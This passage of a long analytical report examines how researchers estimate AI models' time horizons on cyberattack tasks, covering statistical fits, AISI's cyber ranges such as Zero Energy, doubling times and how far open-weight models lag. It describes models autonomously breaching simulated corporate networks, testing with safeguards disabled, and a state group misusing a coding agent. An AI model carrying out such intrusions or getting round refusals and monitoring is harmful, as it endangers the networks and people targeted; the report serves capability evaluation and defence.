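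Statisticians can avoid an infinite horizon by assuming that all AI models share one slope. A model that solves nearly every long task provides almost no evidence about how fast its own success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the slope is shared, the long tasks that older models failed determine how steeply every model's curve drops, including the newest model's. METR's own test favoured the shared slope, and Nguyen and Fithian found that it predicted held-out results better than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures.

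In the simplified suite, with the two task lengths weighted equally, the model that solved five of the six long tasks has a 50% horizon of about 16 hours if the shared slope is 1. Solving the sixth would raise its horizon to 35 hours. With a shared slope of 0.5, solving five gives about 54 hours. Sharing a slope always produces an estimate, but it assumes that the newest model's reliability falls as quickly with task length as its predecessors' did. Researchers would need the missing long tasks to test that assumption.

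Another option is to leave out the models that the suite can't measure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents change the software business, follows METR's rule and omits models with 50% horizons above 16 hours when fitting a trend. This avoids unreliable points, but it selects models by their estimated horizons, which the trend is meant to describe. Suppose two models both have true horizons of 15 hours, and measurement error puts one at 12 and the other at 20. The rule keeps only the underestimate, so the end of the trend is probably too low.

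### Horizons longer than the longest task

Lyptus seems to have reported a horizon longer than any task in its study. The Decoder reported GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon as 10.5 hours with a budget of ten million tokens per task. The unsigned summary of the study lists the longest task as 6.8 hours. If that is right, the horizon is about one and a half times the length of the longest task. With a slope of 1, the fitted curve would predict 61% success on the 6.8-hour task and would stay above 50% for every task in the suite.

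The range of human times is uncertain. If Lyptus kept Cybench's hardest challenge with its first-solve time of almost 25 hours, the 10.5-hour figure would fall inside the range, although with very little data around it. But the summary gives 6.3 hours as the longest Cybench time, so Lyptus probably either dropped the challenge or shortened its time after consulting professionals. The 3.1-hour horizon that Lyptus found with two million tokens is better supported, because several of its benchmarks have tasks both shorter and longer than that.

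A shortage of long tasks can also distort results well below the ceiling. In Peters's first study, where the best models had horizons of about six minutes, o4-mini ranked above the larger o3 only because it solved a few more tasks. He thinks this small difference was enough to decide the ranking because he gave each model one attempt per task and had relatively few tasks longer than about ten minutes. If 20 tasks lie near the point where the curve crosses 50%, one lucky success raises the success rate there by five percentage points, which lengthens the horizon by about a fifth at a slope of 1. He suggested checking the ranking with five attempts per task and more tasks of an hour or longer.

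### Why evaluators have so few

Long tasks are expensive to time. To get completion times from three people on each of 14 16-hour tasks, evaluators would have to pay for 672 hours of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $67,000, nearly the whole budget of the Lyptus project. The real cost would be higher, because roughly half of METR's attempts at its longer tasks failed, and evaluators have to pay for failed attempts too.

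Building the tasks is also slow. AISI's hardest test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

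Some realistic tasks have no human time to measure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found several zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in widely used programs and mobile devices. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had missed them. Nobody is known to have found these flaws before, so evaluators can't look up how long a person took. They could only ask experts to estimate the time, and the estimates would be hard to check.

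### Cyber ranges as long tasks

AISI already has tasks that take people longer than 12 hours, called cyber ranges, but it leaves them out of the horizon calculation. In one of these, "The Last Ones", the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. This involves mapping the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing login details, moving from one computer to the next and reverse-engineering software. McFadyen and colleagues group the 32 steps into nine milestones.

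A range gives more detail than a pass or a fail. AISI plots how many of the 32 steps each model completes on average as its token use grows, so the plot can show progress even for a model that never reaches the database. But the samples are small. AISI averaged ten runs up to 100 million tokens for the stronger models, and only five runs beyond ten million tokens for some earlier ones.

Small samples also limit how well the final results separate the best models. Claude Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts at The Last Ones are compatible with true success rates from about 26% to 88%, and GPT-5.5's three in ten with rates from about 7% to 65%. These ranges overlap too much for this network alone to show that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5. The result was clearer on the second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before Mythos Preview did. AISI got this result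 with a newer version (checkpoint) of the model than the one it had tested earlier.

AISI left the ranges out because it had only two. Adding one of them, The Last Ones, to the simplified suite shows the effect of including a range. If a model succeeds on 95% of 30-minute tasks and matches Mythos Preview's six successes in ten attempts on this network, its 50% horizon is 36 hours using the higher published estimate of how long the attack takes a person (20 hours), and 24 hours using the lower one (14 hours). The curve now crosses 50%, but the crossing point depends on one network and on a human time that AISI could only estimate.

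The token budgets don't match either. AISI gives models up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, and no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Every model would fail it under the token cap for the narrow tasks, and the cap alone would create a ceiling in the fit.

### Zero Energy

The shortage of ranges is easing. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the institute has built a series of harder ranges since April with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no route to compromise deliberately built in.

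According to Help Net Security, the network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps. It has separate administrative domains for corporate systems, management and research. Its defences include single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on the computers, and a special workstation for administrators. The model starts on its own machine with access to the network but no login details. It must recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator account, a scrambled form of the password that can often be used in its place.

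| Model | Completed runs solved | Median running time | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | no solve | no solve |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports the counts of completed runs in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and adds that an unrelated infrastructure problem ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early.

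The models started from an easier position than AISI had intended. An error in the router's setup let them disguise their connections as traffic from inside the network. They skipped the intended first stage of the attack, breaking into the outward-facing computers, and could reach protected internal services directly. They still had no login details. AISI says it will fix the error and test two starting points in the next version, one inside the network and one outside.

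Even with that flaw, the result is strong evidence of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, and GPT-6 Astra, the next model in the table, succeeded in every completed run. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. No one had planted a route, so the models couldn't succeed by recognising a designer's puzzle.

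For measuring horizons, though, a network that one model always fails and the next always solves shows only that the change happened somewhere between them, not how much harder a network the newer models could solve. The two Astra models differ visibly only in time and cost, with GPT-6.2 Astra needing less than half as much of each. This test took AISI five months to build, and it is again too easy to measure the newest models' limits.

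### Running time is a different quantity

The hours in press reports on Zero Energy are running times, not time horizons. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's headline of five hours refers to that run. The median run took almost three times as long as the fastest.

The two Astra models show why running time can't stand in for a horizon. By running time, GPT-6 Astra would have the longer horizon, at 42.6 hours against 15.4, although it was slower and more expensive. Converting running time into human time with a fixed ratio doesn't work either, because the same network would then have two lengths in human time, one nearly three times the other.

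Running time does matter to defenders, because it limits how long they have to notice an attack. Security firms measure dwell time, the number of days between an intruder's entry and its detection. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites figures from the 2026 edition of an annual report by the security company Mandiant. Dwell time was a week or less in about 42% of intrusions, eight to 30 days in 20%, and more than a month in roughly 39%. The paper also uses "time horizon", but to mean the length of an attacker's planning and operation.

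If detection were equally likely at every hour of the first week, a defender would catch an intruder within 15.4 hours about 5% of the time, and within 42.6 hours about 13% of the time. An attack as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's would then usually be over before anyone noticed. This rough calculation may be too favourable to the attacker. A model that tries many approaches in quick succession probably sets off more alarms than a careful person, and Mandiant's figures mostly describe human-paced intrusions.

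### What the test networks leave out

Neither The Last Ones nor Cooling Tower has any defenders. Zero Energy has automatic security software, but no people or AI systems watching for intruders and responding to them. AISI had also switched off one of Windows's protections for stored login details because it didn't work well on the simulated computers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The tests had no penalty for noisy activity, so they can't show whether a model would stay quiet if there were one.

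The simulation leaves out some things that would make a real attack harder and others that would make it easier. The simulated company keeps everything on its own premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security, which AISI didn't test. But it also has no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old machines that real networks accumulate. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

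AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, whereas an ordinary customer would meet refusals and monitoring. An attacker would have to get around those or use an open model without them. However, AISI calls its Zero Energy results a floor, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve them.

Tests also need a goal that a computer can check. In Zero Energy, the goal was a single password hash, while a real intruder might want to copy files unseen over several weeks, or work out which of a thousand documents is valuable. To measure how far its own software tasks are from ordinary work, METR rated each one on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear scope. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives an average score of 3.2, with no task above eight. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when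 people judged the whole result instead of a program checking part of it. These drops may be smaller in hacking, since a stolen password either works or doesn't, but no one has made the same comparison for long cyber tasks.

Models also rarely work alone in real campaigns. Peters cites a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A person who steps in at the few points where a model gets stuck, or picks the next target when one fails, can complete an operation far longer than the model's own horizon. Tests in which a model works unaided in a cyber range don't measure what a person and a model can do together.

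Defenders can use the same models, and a test that only measures whether the attacker succeeds misses this. RAND notes that capture-the-flag challenges measure what AI adds to attack but not to defence. The Zero Energy runs have the same gap, because AISI didn't test what would have happened if the company had used an equally strong model to look for the weaknesses first.

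## From horizons to doubling times

A horizon describes a single model. To find out how fast models are improving, researchers measure the horizons of a series of models and fit a second line through those horizons. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's announcement date and fitted a straight line to the points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon grows by the same factor every month.

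### From a slope to a doubling time

With logarithms to base 2, the line has the form

log2(horizon) = a + b × (release date in months)

Here b is the number of doublings per month. The doubling time is 1/b months, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12b) in a year. If b is 0.25, the horizon doubles every four months and grows eightfold in a year.

If three models came out six months apart with horizons of 10, 30 and 40 minutes, the best-fitting line would rise by two doublings over the 12 months, giving a doubling time of six months. The line would pass through 11, 23 and 46 minutes on the three release dates. Changing the middle model's horizon would move the whole line up or down without changing its slope, because that model came out on the average date. Models released further from the average date affect the slope more, so the oldest and newest have the most influence.

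Some researchers use natural logarithms and report a yearly growth rate instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a rate of 1.93 for METR's software horizons since 2023. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) by 1.93 gives a doubling time of 0.36 years, or 131 days.

Researchers normally fit the line only to models that were the best available when they came out. A small, cheap model from 2025 may have a shorter horizon than a large one from 2024, and including it would make the frontier seem to advance more slowly. Peters tested nine models and fitted the line to seven. One of the two he left out, o4-mini, had the longest horizon of all nine, so he seems to have chosen the models by their general standing and not by his own results. Leaving out o4-mini hardly affected his trend, since it came out on the same day as o3 and did only slightly better.

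### The estimates side by side

The table gives the published doubling times for hacking, followed by those for software. The yearly factors follow from the doubling times.

| Source | Success threshold | Models covered | Limit per task | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hacking** | | | | | |
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | 2019 to June 2025 | 15 or 25 tool calls | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
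| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | since 2019 | 2 million tokens | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, 2026 | 50% | since 2024 | 2 million tokens | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | probably since early 2023 | not stated | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | since late 2024 | 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| **Software** | | | | | |
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 50% | 2019 to early 2025 | METR's own | 207 days (6.8 months) | 3.4 times |
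| METR, newer suite | 50% | 2019 to 2025 | METR's own | 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6 times |
| METR, newer suite | 50% | since 2023 | METR's own | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| METR's data, fitted by AISI | 80% | since late 2024 | METR's own | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

The estimated doubling times for hacking differ by about a factor of two. Over two years, the horizon would grow about fivefold at the slowest of these rates and 34-fold at the fastest.

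METR's long-run trend has been stable. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The enlarged suite gave 196 days, with an interval of 162 to 223, so replacing many of the tasks made little difference. Starting the trend in 2023 made a much larger difference. The interval for that trend is 107 to 161 days, which doesn't overlap the long-run one.

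AISI ran its own fit of METR's data to compare software with hacking at the same threshold and over a similar period. It estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software, close to its 4.7 months for hacking. The match is limited confirmation because many of the same models appear in both datasets. It shows that these models improved at both kinds of work at about the same rate, but not that the next ones will. Peters expected the two trends to be similar because the same things drive both, such as larger models, better training methods and longer reasoning at the time of use.

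### Why the estimates differ

The start date has the clearest effect. Within the Lyptus study, the doubling time falls from 9.8 months to 5.7 when the line starts in 2024 instead of 2019. A single straight line averages slow early growth with fast later growth. For example, if a horizon doubled once a year for four years and then twice a year for two years, a line through yearly measurements would give a doubling time of about nine months, which is too short for the first period and too long for the second.

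The line in that example would also seem to fit very well, with an R² of 0.97, where 1 means every point lies on the line. Peters reports an R² of 0.94 for his trend, so his good fit doesn't rule out a change of pace between 2019 and 2025.

The start date probably also explains most of AISI's revision from eight months to 4.7. AISI doesn't give a start date for its November estimate, but its December 2025 report described growth since early 2023. From then to November 2025, a doubling time of eight months gives about four doublings. From the same start to February 2026, a doubling time of 4.7 months gives more than seven and a half. New models would have had to lengthen the horizon more than tenfold in three months to account for the difference. More likely, AISI found faster growth because its February estimate starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. If so, growth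 had sped up more than a year before that estimate.

Starting a trend late makes it more sensitive to an error in one model's horizon, because a short period contains few doublings. AISI's period of roughly 15 months contains about 3.2. If the newest model's measured horizon were twice its true value, correcting it would leave only 2.2 doublings on a line drawn from the first model to the last, and the doubling time would be nearly seven months. Correcting the same error in a six-year trend would lengthen the doubling time only from 9.8 months to about 11.

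Peters and Lyptus both went back to 2019, but Peters's doubling time is about half of Lyptus's. Much of the difference seems to come from the oldest models. Extending Peters's trend line back from six minutes in June 2025 gives GPT-2, which he dated to November 2019, a horizon of about a thirtieth of a second. Every task in his collection is far longer than that, so none could have confirmed it. In the Lyptus study, according to The Decoder, GPT-2 had a horizon of 30 seconds, about 900 times as long.

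GPT-2 came out more than three years before the average date of Peters's seven models, so it has a large influence on his slope. If it lay on his trend line, raising its horizon to 30 seconds would by itself lengthen his doubling time from five months to about eight and a half. The horizons for GPT-2 and GPT-3 also depend on his assumption that both would score zero on the 190 competition puzzles, which make up about a third of each model's results. None of his models came out between March 2022 and June 2024, partly because providers had withdrawn some he wanted to test, such as GPT-4.

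Other choices matter less, or their effects are harder to separate. The success threshold made no difference to AISI's November estimate and almost none to METR's. AISI found a steeper trend with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Errors in human times also affect the slope if they grow or shrink with task length.

### What happens when one model is left out

AISI acknowledges that it fits its trend to only a few models. To check whether any one of them determined the result, it refitted the line with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year.

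The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months isn't a confidence interval, but it can be used to estimate one. The jackknife, a standard statistical method, uses the results of leaving out models to estimate how much a figure would vary with a different sample of models. Here it gives a standard error of at least about 0.6 months, and so a 95% interval of roughly three and a half to six months or wider. The upper end is still well below eight months, so the faster pace since late 2024 doesn't seem to result from which models AISI happened to test.

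The test can't detect errors that all the models share, because every refitted line uses the same tasks, human times, token cap and start date. *The Customer Is the Builder* has a similar limit. It resamples METR's models 10,000 times to put a band around its trend, but as the paper notes, the band leaves out uncertainty about METR's choice of tasks.

*Think Fast* (2026), which measures how well models answer questions without first writing out their reasoning, also left out each benchmark in turn and refitted the trend using only questions with real human solve times. The doubling time held up in every case. AISI could run a similar check on the roughly one third of its tasks that it has timed people on. But an estimate can pass all of these tests and still be uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. When the researchers added tasks with several rounds of interaction, they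 estimated a doubling time of 319 days, with an interval of 155 to 612. Their doubling times also ranged from 246 to 387 days between subject areas, though they consider these differences noisy.

### A jump or a faster trend

AISI calculated the 4.7-month doubling time before it tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both models came out in April 2026 and far exceeded both of AISI's trends. Including them in the fit would shorten the doubling time, but AISI says it is unclear whether their results are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

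After a one-time jump, horizons would continue to double every 4.7 months from a higher level, whereas in a faster trend they would double in less time. For example, if the old line predicted a one-hour horizon for April 2026 and the new models reached four hours, the best models eight months later would have a horizon of about 13 hours after a one-time jump, or about 42 hours if the pace had doubled. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in the same month, so their results alone can't show whether the pace has changed. AISI's narrow suite couldn't distinguish a 13-hour horizon from a 42-hour one, because its longest task takes 12 hours.

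Some evidence points to a faster trend. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI concluded from GPT-5.5's results that Mythos Preview's abilities were a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, not a one-off. The abilities are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one company's model, although a single improvement that several companies adopted at about the same time would look the same. The pace may also have been rising before April. Clark quotes the Lyptus researchers as saying that GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, both from early 2026, were already above the researchers' two trend lines.

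Software data points the other way. When AISI added Mythos Preview to its fit of METR's software horizons, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 months to 4. If the fit contains between six and 15 evenly spaced models, Mythos Preview was only about half a doubling above the software line. The jump seems to have been much larger in hacking than in software, unless METR also had too few long tasks to measure the full software jump. The model may have improved especially at hacking, or AISI's hacking estimate may be too high because the model solved nearly everything in the suite.

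The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, titled a section of its *The AI Security Landscape* "Frontier AI Capabilities Remain on Trend". The section's evidence includes Mythos Preview becoming the first model to complete every Cybench challenge and GPT-5.5 solving one of AISI's cyber ranges. Neither result supports the heading very well. A perfect benchmark score only sets a minimum for a model's ability, so it can't show whether the model is on the trend or far above it.

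Results since May 2026 suggest that progress has stayed fast, but they are success rates, not time horizons. Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a few months later. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a complete attack, average success rose from 27% to 59%. On FrontierCyber, a test on real software and hardware, it rose from 14% to 63% at the easy level, from 15% to 30% at the medium level and from 17% to 39% at the hard level. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level.

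A logistic curve can roughly convert these scores into growth in horizon, because it makes the odds of success on a fixed set of tasks proportional to the horizon raised to the power of the slope β. On CyScenarioBench the odds rose about 3.9-fold, so with a slope of 1 the horizon would have nearly quadrupled, or doubled about twice, in a few months. The FrontierCyber results imply anything from a 2.4-fold to a tenfold increase. These figures are consistent with a doubling time shorter than 4.7 months, but they compare only two models from one company, and the slope is a guess. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty levels may not reflect how hard the tasks are for AI models.

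AISI also tested the Astra models, but on a simulated network called Zero Energy (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The result is a count of successful runs, so it can't extend a trend line of time horizons. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling progress since April "striking" and seeing no evidence that the acceleration will slow down. The network results support the first claim, but the second is harder to assess without a new time horizon, because steady growth can also produce a run of impressive results.

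### Why horizons from different studies don't form one line

Combining the two studies into one trend gives much faster growth than either found on its own data. Peters found a horizon of six minutes for the best models of June 2025, and Lyptus found 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026. Together, these figures would mean a 31-fold increase in eight months, or one doubling every 1.6 months, which is about 170-fold growth a year.

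Lyptus's own trend gives a better idea of how much models improved between the two dates. At one doubling every 5.7 months, the horizon grows about 2.6-fold in eight months. Dividing 3.1 hours by 2.6 suggests that the best models of mid-2025 would have had a horizon of about 70 minutes by Lyptus's methods, roughly 12 times what Peters measured. Most of the 31-fold increase therefore comes from the change of method. Models may have improved by a little more than 2.6-fold, since the newest ones were above the Lyptus trend.

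Nearly everything about the measurement changed between the two studies, much of it because Peters and Payne set out to improve on the first study. Changing the tasks, human times, attempts or prompts can raise or lower every horizon. If a change multiplies every horizon by the same factor, the doubling time within a study stays the same, but a trend line drawn from one study to the other would include the change as if it were progress.

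Combining the earliest studies gives an equally absurd result in the other direction. Palisade's one-hour figure from May 2025 and Peters's six-minute figure from July would imply that AI's time horizon for hacking fell by 90% in two months.

Lyptus also tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two newest models in Peters's trend. The ratio between each model's two horizons would give a factor for converting between the studies' horizons, but a factor based on two models would be rough and might not hold for much weaker or stronger ones.

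### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers can also use a trend to measure how far one group of models is behind another. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. This matters for hacking because users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and the developer can't monitor or withdraw the copies. To find a model's lag, researchers look up the date at which the frontier line reached the model's horizon and count the months from then to the model's release. In a formula,

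lag = doubling time × log2(frontier horizon / open-weight horizon)

where the frontier horizon is the line's value on the day the open-weight model came out.

Lyptus reported that GLM-5, an open-weight model from early 2026, was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. The doubling time since 2024 is also 5.7 months. If the researchers measured the lag along that trend line, GLM-5's horizon was half the trend's value at its release date and less than half that of the best closed models.

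In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI found the earlier closed model whose results were most like the open-weight model's and counted the months between their releases. This method doesn't use time horizons, so errors in human times or a fitted curve can't affect it. But the estimate can only be as precise as the spacing between the closed models AISI tested.

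On 70 of AISI's narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI found the same matches on its full set of 96 tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens.

The gap was wider on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was released. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

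Irregular's results also suggest that open-weight models are further behind on long tasks. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model's overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with lower reliability. GLM-5.2 didn't solve any CyScenarioBench challenges, though it often completed the early stages of an attack. A single lag in months therefore hides the fact that open-weight models are close behind on short tasks but further back on complete attacks.

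AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has shortened, but the ratio between the frontier and open-weight horizons may not have shrunk. If horizons double every eight months, an eight-month lag makes the frontier horizon twice as long as the open-weight one. If they double every 4.7 months, a lag of five and a half months makes it about 2.25 times as long.

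For defenders, the lag in months is more useful, because it is the time they have before anyone can use today's best AI hacking abilities without safeguards. A lag of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warns, however, that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jump.

### Extending the line

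Peters wrote that if time horizons double every five months, a six-minute horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years. His figures imply a shorter time. Six minutes has to double about 8.6 times to reach a 40-hour working week, which takes 3.6 years, and 10.7 times to reach the 168 hours of a calendar week, which takes 4.5 years.

The date when the 50% horizon reaches 40 hours depends heavily on the starting point and growth rate used. Starting from Lyptus's 3.1 hours in February 2026, the horizon reaches 40 hours in November 2027 at the pace since 2024, and in early 2029 at the pace since 2019. Starting from the 10.5 hours that GPT-5.3 Codex reached with ten million tokens, it does so in January 2027 at the faster pace. Estimates from one study give dates two years apart, and no hacking suite yet has enough 40-hour tasks to show when a model reaches that horizon.

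Researchers also need a reason to expect the growth to continue. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) presents an explanation from Sinha and colleagues (2026). Their model, like Ord's constant-hazard model, treats a task as a series of independent steps, each with the same small chance of error, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If the error rate falls as a power of training compute, and developers increase that compute exponentially, the horizon also grows exponentially.

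This would explain the straight line, but Ord gave up the constant-hazard model because it didn't fit METR's data. The explanation also makes the trend depend on computing power growing at the same rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a 2025 estimate that 46% of the growth in software horizons comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 285 days.

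So far, extrapolations have mostly underestimated growth. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to predict a software horizon of a working month, 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At their 207-day doubling time, the horizon should have grown from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 to about six hours a year later. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, and even the lower end of METR's interval, 8.5 hours, was above the prediction. If 16 hours is right and the horizon doubles every 131 days, it would reach a working month in mid-2027.

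AISI's forecasts have missed in the same direction. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat its February trend within about two months, and the Zero Energy result also surprised the institute. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, according to Engadget. Even an accurate doubling time wouldn't have given AISI the right date for that result, because it has never placed its ranges on the same scale as its narrow tasks. AISI describes the exponential curve as an imperfect model, not a prediction.
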